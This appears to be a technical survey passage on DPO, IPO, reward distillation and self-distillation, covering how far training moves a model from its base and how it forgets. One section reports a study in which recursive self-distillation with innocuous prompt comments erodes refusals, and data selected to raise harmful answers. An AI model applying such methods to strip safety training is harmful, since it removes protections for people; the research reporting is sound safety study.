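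How much this matters depends on how much probability the bucket holds. Dhouib and colleagues use a residual bucket that generally holds only about 10⁻⁵ of the probability. Where the student matches that total, no tail token can have a higher probability than the total, however the student divides it. If the student matched it at every position in a 300-token answer, the chance of the answer containing any tail token would be about 0.3 per cent. Training with a bucket this small would work against the kind of takeover that Li and colleagues saw, but only at positions covered by the training data.

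When the bucket is larger, developers can add a check on individual tokens. *ReTaCo* (2026) combines a bucket with sampled reverse KL, which still works when the sampled token lies in the tail. This check can detect a tail token that has become too likely, but it almost never detects one that has become too rare, because the student seldom samples it.

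## What distribution does preference training aim at, and does β keep the model near its base?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from an explicit objective. Let b(y) be the probability that the base model gives a whole answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, b)

where KL(π, b) is the reverse KL, taken here over whole answers. The first term is the average reward, and the second charges a price of β for every nat of distance from the base model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the exact solution to this problem. Whether β keeps a DPO-trained model near its base depends on what that solution looks like and on whether DPO's training data lead to it.

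### The base model reweighted by reward

The solution is

π*(y) = b(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/b(y) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

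Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

With β at 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 7.4 for C. B becomes the most likely answer because the base model produced it three times as often as C. With β at 0.1, the factors are 1, 148 and about 22,000, and C gets nearly all the probability. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.30 nats with β at 0.5 and 2.18 nats with β at 0.1.

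The optimum π* can move only a limited distance from the base model b. The base model has a KL of zero from itself, and J is at least as high for π* as for b, so β · KL(π*, b) can't exceed the gain in average reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL is at most 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is 10 nats per answer, or an average of 0.05 nats per token for a 200-token answer. A model that reached π* would stay fairly close to its base on the prompts in question.

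### From rewards to comparisons

DPO trains on comparisons instead of rewards. The Bradley–Terry model relates the two by setting the probability that a judge prefers y to u at σ(r(y) − r(u)). In the example, judges would prefer C to A 73 per cent of the time and C to B 62 per cent of the time.

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. At the optimum, the difference in reward between two answers is therefore β times the margin between them. The rewards of C and A differ by 1, so the margin is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5.

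Suppose that a very large number of judges compare C with A, and the dataset contains every verdict. As in the earlier example of judges who split 60 to 40, DPO's average gradient vanishes when σ(βm) equals the share of judges who prefer C. That share is 0.73, so βm is 1. With β at 0.1, training stops at a margin of 10 nats, the same margin as in the reward-weighted distribution. Each label is hard, but the split among the judges reflects the size of the difference in reward. So in theory DPO has a soft target over answers, much as tokens sampled from a teacher average out to the teacher's distribution.

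Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning against the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' preferences poorly. But a finite best-fitting reward has to exist, and the comparisons have to connect all the answers. If the possible answers are A, B and C and the data compare only A with C, the loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to C's but doesn't constrain B's, so infinitely many distributions minimize it.

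### One label per pair

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that real datasets often contain only one or a few verdicts for each pair. If the only label favours C over A, C has won 100 per cent of their comparisons, however other judges would have decided. The loss becomes −log σ(βm), which keeps falling as m grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous verdict implies an infinite difference in reward, which is still infinite after dividing by β. A few more judges don't solve the problem, because if 80 per cent of people prefer C, three judges will all choose it 51 per cent of the time.

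Fisch and colleagues prove that if every answer appears in only one pair and the model has a free parameter for each answer, every global minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, for any positive β. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a minimum, but doesn't make the margins there finite. The proof also shows that likelihood displacement could move nearly all the probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data, because a minimum requires only that the rejected answers have zero probability and the chosen answers keep some, however small.

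Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small scale. They trained three logits, one for each possible answer, on three comparisons that ranked the answers from best to worst. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top-ranked answer at every penalty strength they tried. It likewise drove the probability of an answer that had never won a comparison to zero. They expect this second outcome to be common in real data, where most possible answers appear rarely or only once.

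A language model shares its weights among all pairs, so it might lack the freedom that the proof assumes. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this by flipping preference labels at random. A DPO-trained model memorised the random labels completely, while a separate reward model built on the same network and trained in the same way stayed at chance. They argue that DPO can fit individual labels much more easily because it adds up log-ratios over every token in an answer, using an output layer with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, whereas the reward model computes its score with a single vector of weights.

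This is also one reason the older procedure with a separate reward model may be less prone to overfitting. If all the labels favor the same response, fitting them exactly would require infinite rewards there too, but in practice developers regularize the reward model and it underfits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final model close to its base, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping the reward model.

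### IPO's finite margin

The same researchers trace DPO's overfitting to its use of log-odds. If a share p of judges prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to this difference, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, although the second change hardly matters. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses p itself, which cannot exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as the objective J with the reward set to the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the base model.

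A constant τ takes the place of β, and the loss for one pair is

L = ( m − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats. If training overshoots the target, the loss rises and pulls the margin back. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each starting at probability 0.5, and every judge prefers the same one. DPO moves that answer's probability towards 1 at any β. IPO moves it to 0.99 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10, so τ controls how far the model moves from its base.

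If the data contain conflicting verdicts on a pair, IPO's target for that pair shrinks. At τ = 0.1, a 60 to 40 split gives a target of 5 · (0.6 − 0.4), or 1 nat. With one label per pair, every pair has the same target of 5 nats, no matter how much better the chosen answer is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target because it strengthens the training signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it on pairs with a large difference.

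Fisch and colleagues also found that adding a consistent comparison can reduce the separation IPO produces. If the data rank y3 above y2 and y2 above y1, IPO with a target of 5 nats separates y3 from y1 by 10 nats. Adding a comparison that ranks y3 above y1 should increase confidence in the ranking, but it reduces the separation to 6.7 nats.

IPO also controls only the margin between the two answers, so both can still become much less likely. Its finite target does not make it the better method in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems without language models. When Zhang and colleagues trained two language models on UltraFeedback, IPO had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (11.8 against 15.1 per cent for Mistral-7B, and 14.4 against 18.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B).

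### Soft preference labels

Developers can also keep DPO's loss and soften the label. If they assume that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βm) − ε · log σ(−βm)

The slope is zero where σ(βm) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. This gives the following targets in nats:

| Assumed error rate ε | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 9.2 |
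| 0.1 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

β now helps to determine where training stops, as the theory intended. But a finite margin can still be very large. At 22 nats, the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

A soft preference label is a single number about two complete answers, though it is easily confused with a soft target over the vocabulary. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With ε and β both at 0.1, it is lowest when the chosen answer's change exceeds the rejected one's by about 22 nats, whether the chosen answer gains 11 nats and the rejected one loses 11, or they lose 30 and 52 respectively.

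The reward-weighted distribution implies a soft target for each token. In the three-answer example, suppose A and C open with "Hello" and B opens with "Hi". The base model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.70, and the optimum at β = 0.5 gives it 0.62. In general, a token's optimal probability is its base probability times the average of exp(r/β) over everything the base model might write after it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Long answers have far too many possible continuations to compute this average exactly, and a preference pair supplies only two of them.

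### Distilling a judge into the model

A constant ε gives every pair the same target, although some comparisons are much closer than others. Two methods instead use a model trained to judge answers to set a separate target for each pair. Their developers call this distillation, but the teacher model scores whole answers and provides no next-token distributions.

Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference pairs. They then train the language model with the loss

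L = ( r(y) − r(u) − βm )²

so that the best margin is the difference in reward divided by β. A difference of 0.5 at β = 0.1 gives a target of 5 nats, and a difference of 0.1 gives 1 nat. A reward model outputs finite numbers, so every target is finite. If the training pairs cover all possible answers, the minimum of this loss is exactly π* for that reward model. The method can also use pairs that nobody has labelled.

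Because a reward model can be wrong, they also tried a cautious version that penalizes the forward KL from the base model. It can also use several reward models, selecting for each batch the one that best matches the language model's current margins.

The experiments used TL;DR summaries, with one reward model, the oracle, standing in for human judgement. The oracle tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Sets of 30,000 pairs were selected so that the share in which the longer summary won ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across sets. When that share was half or less, all the versions with reward distillation got higher oracle scores than both DPO and IPO. The version with five reward models generally did best. DPO with the KL penalty but no reward model did not do as well as the versions with reward distillation.

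The advantage was much smaller on a dataset of helpful dialogue without an artificial bias. A language model acting as judge preferred the DPO-trained model to its starting point on 64.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 65.6 per cent for distillation from one reward model and 65.8 per cent for the five-model version. In a direct comparison, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2 per cent of the time.

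Fisch and colleagues also found that when they added a KL penalty to either DPO or reward distillation, the KL from the base model grew less during training, and both the chosen and the rejected answers lost less probability. This is evidence that a direct KL penalty reduces drift, but it doesn't show that reward distillation alone keeps the model closer to its base.

The second method, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps DPO's cross-entropy and changes the label. They train a judge on the same pairs and let q be its probability that the chosen answer really is better. The soft label is

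α + (1 − α) · q

where α is the weight on the original hard label. If q is 0.7 and α is 0, the best margin at β = 0.1 is 8.5 nats. With α at 0.5 the label rises to 0.85 and the best margin to 17 nats. If the judge disagrees with the recorded label and puts q at 0.3, α = 0 reverses the direction of training, while α = 0.5 still favours the recorded choice by 6 nats.

They compared this method, DP3O, with others on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model labelled the training data and scored the results. CDPO is DPO with the same soft label for every pair. In iterative DPO, the model being trained writes new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. The table gives the win rate in per cent, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers.

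| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63 | 49 | 38 |
| CDPO | 55 | 42 | 38 |
| Reward distillation | 65 | 55 | 38 |
| DP3O | 68 | 60 | 40 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 73 | 54 | 11 |

CDPO did worse than DPO on clean labels and when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, even though only CDPO has a finite optimum. Softening every label by the same amount evidently isn't enough. DP3O did better than DPO at all three noise levels, which suggests that the useful information is in how q differs between pairs. DP3O did worse when the researchers replaced the judge with the preferences implied by a DPO-trained model.

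Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, though it was nearly five points behind on clean labels. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for ordinary DPO. It modestly outperformed ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 17.6 against 15.1 per cent for Mistral-7B and 19.3 against 18.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B. These scores measure answer quality, and a higher win rate doesn't imply less drift from the base model.

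### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when training pursues an imperfect measure of quality so far that real quality falls. A KL penalty gives only limited protection against this. If the model moves all its probability to an answer that the base model writes once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is then about 1.4, so a reward model that overrates the answer by 1.4 is enough to offset it. The χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, would be about a million for the same change, so a penalty based on it would discourage the change far more strongly.

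In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They had seen performance decline slightly during a dialogue run and wondered whether this was over-optimisation. According to Fisch and colleagues, Rafailov and others proved in a 2024 follow-up that minima of the DPO loss can give probability to answers outside the training data. The model may then favour answers that no judge has compared.

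The last row of the table above is a more recent example. On clean labels, the win rate of iterative DPO rose from 41 to 62 to 73 per cent over the three rounds. With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, it fell from 19 to 13 to 11 per cent, and the average reward ended 1.5 points below that of the starting model. The judge had learned from almost random labels, and the procedure selected for its mistakes by choosing the best and worst of several answers. DPO on the original pairs used the same noisy labels but reached a win rate of 38 per cent.

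### Why DPO may still stay close to its base

An infinite optimum matters little if training stops long before reaching it. If a pair's margin m grows at a rate proportional to the scale factor β · σ(−βm), as it roughly would under plain gradient descent, the number of steps needed to reach βm = u is proportional to u + e^u − 1. Reaching βm = 10 therefore takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching βm = 5. Adam partly cancels this slowdown, but the margin still can't become infinite in a finite number of steps.

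Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a way to limit overfitting. But Fisch and colleagues point out that stopping early enough to prevent likelihood displacement in pairs of similar answers may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers differ more.

Fresh pairs address the cause more directly. During a first pass over the data, every label is a new draw from the judges, so the average gradient is the same as with unlimited data. The loss on unlimited data has a finite optimum as long as judges sometimes disagree about similar pairs. Fresh pairs don't solve the problem if a fixed rule or a reward model always picks the higher-scoring answer, because then even fresh labels never conflict.

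The sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues had labels of this kind, but drift stayed moderate. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using preference pairs in which the preferred continuation was always the one a sentiment classifier scored as more positive. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 and measured reward and KL every 100 steps until convergence. At every level of KL, DPO obtained a higher reward than the other methods, including the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The model was small and the task simple, but the result shows that DPO can gain a lot of reward without moving far from the base model.

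β can therefore matter in a run of ordinary length even when it has no effect on the final optimum. Fisch and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 on their summaries and found that the best one depended on the data, with lower values working better as longer summaries won more of the comparisons. A value of β that suits one dataset and number of steps may be a poor choice for another, so developers need to check its effect by measuring the KL of the trained model.

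## How far does self-distillation move a model, and when does it go wrong?

In self-distillation, the teacher can be the frozen base model with an extra prompt. If the student learns to match this teacher exactly without seeing the prompt, it ends up as far from the base model as the prompt alone would have moved it. DPO on preference pairs with one label each has no such end point.

### The distance set by the prompt

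*CRISP* (2026) turns this into a bound for a method that teaches a model to reason more briefly. The teacher's prompt contains an instruction to solve a mathematics problem concisely, the student's prompt lacks it, and training minimizes the reverse KL on text that the student writes. The bound uses total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the total variation between two models is 0.15, no event, such as giving a correct answer, can be more than 15 percentage points likelier under one than under the other. The bound is

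Total variation from the base model ≤ √(ε/2) + gap

Here ε is the KL divergence that remains between the student and the teacher after training, and the gap is the total variation distance between the base model's answers with and without the instruction. Both are averages over prompts. The student's distance from the unprompted base model is at most its distance from the prompted base model (the teacher) plus the distance between the prompted and unprompted models. Pinsker's inequality limits the first term to √(ε/2), and the second is the gap. If ε is 0.02 nats and the gap is 0.05, the bound is √0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15.

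This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the ε in the formula is the KL summed over a whole answer, while training programs usually report an average per token. If the average is 0.02 nats per token and answers have 500 tokens, ε is 10 nats and √(ε/2) is about 2.2. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound of 2.2 is uninformative. The average also covers only the training prompts, and a model can stay close to its base on mathematics problems while changing on other kinds of prompts.

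The gap is also unlikely to be small for an instruction that changes answer length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model Qwen3-8B averaged 4,884 tokens per answer without an instruction and 2,983 with the stronger of two conciseness instructions. Answers longer than 4,000 tokens, for example, must have become much less likely.

Finally, the bound restarts whenever the teacher changes. *CRISP* copies the student's weights into the teacher every 50 steps, and the bound then limits the distance from the new teacher instead of the original model. With a bound of 0.15 for each period, the total after seven periods is 1.05, which is again too large to rule anything out.

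The milder instruction alone shortened Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 by 21.5 per cent. After 99 steps of training with a frozen teacher, the student's answers without the prompt were 18 per cent shorter, close to the prompt's own effect. When the teacher and student shared one copy of the weights, the answers were 31.6 per cent shorter at step 50, a larger reduction than the prompt had produced in the original model.

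### Evidence that self-distillation forgets little

Hübotter and colleagues tested forgetting after training Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming questions. Their teacher saw the error messages from a failed attempt, or a correct solution if the student had found one in the same batch. They compared their method, SDPO, with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Another comparison model had supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by the initial teacher. The four tests to the right of the programming score played no part in training:

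| Training | Programming (%) | Format instructions (%) | Hard requests (%) | Creative writing (%) | Knowledge (%) | Average of the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

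SDPO gained 20.9 points on programming and lost an average of 1.1 points on the other tests, compared with 1.7 for GRPO and 2.1 for fine-tuning. SDPO therefore forgot the least, but only by a point or less. Most of each method's loss came from the two tests graded by a language model. The programming score comes from the problems the model trained on, checked with a larger set of unit tests, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of soft targets, because SDPO trained on the student's own text and let the teacher improve as well.

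Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, the supervised models had lost more performance on six unrelated benchmarks than the GRPO models. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

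In a small image classifier it accounted for 96 per cent, and the researchers could also test there whether the choice of target caused the difference. The network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many output distributions were equally correct. Suppose the base network sees a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.4 to the odd digits combined. The nearest fully correct distribution drops the odd digits and rescales the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, which gives a reverse KL from the base of 0.51 nats. A dataset that always labels this image "8" is just as correct, but it leads to a distribution 1.61 nats away.

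When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct distribution nearest to the base model, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The target distribution therefore mattered more than the algorithm. These experiments did not include self-distillation or DPO, but they suggest checking in both cases whether the target is close to the base model compared with other distributions that solve the task equally well.

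### Why the teacher is not the nearest solution

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this test to SDPO and prove that its target is usually further from the base model than the task requires. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.30, solves it with a diagram with probability 0.10, and gets it wrong with probability 0.60. The nearest distribution with a success rate of 80 per cent doubles the probability of each kind of correct answer and divides the probability of a wrong one by three, giving 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Its reverse KL from the base model is 0.33 nats.

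Now suppose the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution that uses a diagram. The teacher may also succeed 80 per cent of the time, but with probabilities of 0.10 for algebra, 0.70 for a diagram and 0.20 for a wrong answer. This distribution is 1.03 nats from the base, which is 0.70 nats further than the nearest distribution with the same success rate. According to the theorem, this excess equals the KL divergence between the two distributions. It is zero only if they agree at every prefix that a perfectly trained student reaches.

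Nothing makes a teacher with one solution in its prompt keep the base model's relative probabilities for the other solutions. It tends to assign more probability to text that shares the given solution's method, layout and even quirks. Training on the student's own text does not remove this bias, because the teacher still sets the targets at each position in that text.

The theorem compares SDPO's target with an ideal distribution, but doesn't prove that GRPO reaches that ideal. It also assumes that the student matches its target perfectly. SDPO shows its teacher different solutions at different times, so the teacher's preferences vary and may partly cancel in the average that the student learns. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much excess drift occurs in practice.

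### One domain or several in a row

Wang and colleagues trained each model on one of four domains and gave every model the same ten tests, two per domain, one of logic puzzles and one of general knowledge. The table shows the average score on the ten tests and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept the SDPO teacher frozen.

| Trained on | GRPO, average (%) | SDPO, average (%) | GRPO, GPQA (%) | SDPO, GPQA (%) |
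|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| Science | 63.0 | 68.0 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| Tool use | 63.2 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Coding | 62.0 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 60.3 |

SDPO had a higher average than GRPO in three of the four cases and came within 0.2 points of it in the other. Training on mathematics with SDPO raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, while GRPO reached 44.7. The losses were concentrated in a few tests. GPQA scores fell in every SDPO run, and accuracy on logic puzzles dropped from 81.6 to 74.5 per cent after training on mathematics. Wang and colleagues found the largest drops on tasks moderately similar to the training data. They suggest that such tasks are close enough for the training to change the model's answers but too different to benefit.

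The results reversed when one model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO again scored higher than GRPO on mathematics and science just after training on them. By the end of the sequence, its accuracy on mathematics had fallen from 56.4 to 34.4 per cent, and it scored 9.9 per cent on tool use, against the base model's 48.9. It had also fallen below the base model on logic and general knowledge. GRPO learned less at each stage but finished above the base model in every category.

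The two studies' measurements do not conflict, because Hübotter and colleagues trained on one task and measured forgetting once. On coding, which both studies tested, SDPO learned more than GRPO and held up well on most other tests. The studies disagree about what this implies for training a model on many tasks in sequence. Hübotter and colleagues present low forgetting as useful for such training but did not try it. The later study did and found serious damage, but it used only one order of four domains, so it shows that the damage can happen but not how often to expect it.

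The study supports its theory only indirectly. SDPO changed the weights more than GRPO did, and also changed the content of the answers more, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). Neither measurement is the KL divergence in the theorem. The learning rate could also contribute to such differences, since it had a large effect on forgetting in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues.

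Wang and colleagues partly reversed the damage from training on one domain by averaging the weights of the model trained on mathematics with its original weights, which raised GPQA accuracy from 58.7 to 62.3 per cent. A variant kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix, then halved them. Accuracy on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5 to 79.4 per cent, but AIME accuracy fell from 56.4 to 50.2 per cent.

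### Frozen and moving teachers

A frozen teacher limits both how far the student can move and what it can learn, so developers often update the teacher as the student changes. A small effect of the prompt can then accumulate. Suppose the teacher's prompt raises the log-odds of an opening word by 0.2 nats, and the word starts with a probability of 1 per cent. With a frozen teacher, a student that matches the teacher exactly stops at 1.2 per cent. If the teacher instead copies the student's weights after each round, and the prompt adds another 0.2 nats each time, the log-odds rise by 5 nats over 25 rounds and the word reaches a probability of 60 per cent.

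Three studies compared teachers that moved at different speeds. Fast updates gave the worst result in each:

| Task and test | Base model (%) | Frozen teacher (%) | Slow or occasional updates (%) | Fast updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 27.9 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 36.1 |
| Mathematics training, average of five tests | 67.4 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 65.3 |
| Concise reasoning, AIME 2024 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 6.7 |

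The programming scores come from Hübotter and colleagues. Their fast teacher always had the student's current weights, and training with it eventually diverged. Their slow teacher mixed the current teacher with the initial one. A teacher that used a running average of the student's weights did about as well as the slow teacher, at 49.3 per cent. With standard errors of up to 0.9 points, neither of these two was clearly better than the frozen teacher.

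The mathematics scores are from Wang and colleagues, who also separated the effect of how far the teacher moves from the effect of how often it moves. In their fast setting, the teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at every step, or about 40 per cent over ten steps. A teacher that instead moved 40 per cent of the way once every ten steps gave better results, raising the average from 65.3 to 71.8 per cent and AIME accuracy from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent. Since the overall rate of movement was about the same, the continual change in the target probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. The best speed also depended on the task. When the training data were science questions, the 5 per cent teacher gave a higher score on the science test than the frozen one did, 72.3 against 69.5 per cent.

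In the runs on concise reasoning, *CRISP* copied the student's weights into the teacher every 1, 10, 30 or 50 steps. Copying after every step ruined the model. Copying every 10 steps cut the number of tokens on MATH-500 by 64 per cent, but AIME 2024 accuracy fell to 49.6 per cent. Copying every 50 steps only delayed the problem. When that run continued for a full pass over the data, the answers kept getting shorter and AIME 2024 accuracy dropped to about 57 per cent. A developer who keeps updating the teacher therefore has to decide when to stop training, while freezing the teacher partly settles this in advance.

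The direction of the KL also mattered. When the teacher was copied from the student every 50 steps, reverse KL kept MATH-500 accuracy at 95.7 per cent, but forward KL reduced it to 5.7 per cent, and the answers grew to nearly the maximum of 30,000 tokens. *CRISP* attributes this to the moving teacher, since forward KL can shift probability towards text that the student never writes. But the teacher had been updated only once before the measurement at step 99, so its movement may not explain the whole collapse. Piskorz and colleagues, by contrast, found forward KL more robust with a fixed teacher of a different size.

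### Losing refusals through repeated self-distillation

A teacher that is updated during training can also change behaviour that nobody intended to train. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The teacher received the same request as the student, plus a short comment such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the teacher used the student's new weights, and the updated model wrote the next answer.

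They tried two versions of the loss. In the off-policy version, the model wrote answers with the comment in its prompt, and the loss was forward KL. In the on-policy version, it wrote answers without the comment, and the loss was reverse KL. They then measured how often the trained model complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which had appeared in training. They also used StrongREJECT to score how harmful the model's answers to another 313 requests were.

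Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. With "I like Owls", Phi-4 reached 89 per cent. On-policy training generally raised compliance less, to between 47 and 57 per cent with "Excellent", though Qwen3 reached 73 per cent with "I like Owls". StrongREJECT scores rose as well. A control comment, "Do not help with my request", did not increase compliance. The on-policy and off-policy versions also differed in KL direction and learning rate, so the gap between them doesn't show that on-policy text is safer.

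When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the comments "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the untrained models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell. A student that matched a frozen teacher should therefore have been about as safe as the base model. To test this, they kept the off-policy teacher at its initial weights and trained the student repeatedly on the teacher's 20 safe answers. Compliance did not rise, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reduced it slightly. The frozen teacher's answers also stayed the same throughout, so this test does not separate the effect of moving targets from that of newly written text.

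They suggest that the comment slightly shifts the first few tokens of the answer and that repetition amplifies the shift. Consistent with this, the KL from the initial model grew during training and was concentrated in the opening tokens, where earlier work had also found much of the effect of safety training. But training can't simply have repeated the comment's first effect, as in the arithmetic above, because that effect did not favour compliance. The comment's influence must have changed as the model changed. They don't explain why some comments lead to compliance and others to refusal.

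Adding ordinary requests to the training set did not reliably prevent the problem. The table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on mixtures of harmful and randomly written harmless prompts, 20 in all:

| Harmful share of prompts | Qwen3, off-policy (%) | Qwen3, on-policy (%) | Phi-4, off-policy (%) | Phi-4, on-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 31 | 26 | 26 |
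| 75% | 88 | 49 | 99 | 79 |
| 50% | 84 | 48 | 94 | 98 |
| 25% | 72 | 14 | 90 | 75 |

Training on random harmless prompts alone did not cause misalignment. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the harmless prompts whose updates most increased the likelihood of harmful answers, off-policy training on them raised compliance to 83 per cent for Qwen3 and 70 per cent for Phi-4. This shows that harmless-looking data can be unsafe. It does not show that a developer is likely to pick such data by accident, because the search needed a model that had already lost its refusals.

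In a more realistic test, a second language model played a user who reacted to each answer. Compliance rose to up to 64 per cent off-policy and 55 per cent on-policy. The simulated user was told to accept refusals and, in the on-policy version, to give only positive feedback. Once the model began to comply, the user therefore praised harmful answers too, and the later feedback was no longer harmless.

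The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest (32 billion) rose by 64 points. Larger models respond more strongly to what is in their prompts, which may give the teacher more influence. Scores for grade-school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

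All these figures come from the checkpoint with the highest harmfulness scores on a separate set of questions, after the researchers excluded models that wrote nonsense more than 5 per cent of the time. With longer training, the models eventually broke down, for example by repeating the comment. A teacher with the student's current weights is also the design that performed worst in the studies of programming and concise reasoning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it only with a frozen teacher, so it is still unknown whether refusals survive with a slowly updated one.

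### Errors, doubt and diversity

A frozen teacher avoids these runaway effects, but it can correct a mistake only if its prompt changes the prediction at that point. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia. With an instruction to be concise, the teacher will probably still give it about 0.9. The KL is then close to zero, just as it would be if both copies were right, and the student keeps the error. By Pinsker's inequality, if the remaining KL is 0.02 nats per answer, the student's accuracy is at most 10 points above or below the teacher's.

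Feedback from outside the model can supply information the teacher lacks. In the programming experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, the error messages came from running the code, and the student became more accurate than its initial teacher. The teacher must still be able to use the feedback, though. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that is probably less able to identify a mistake from an error message.

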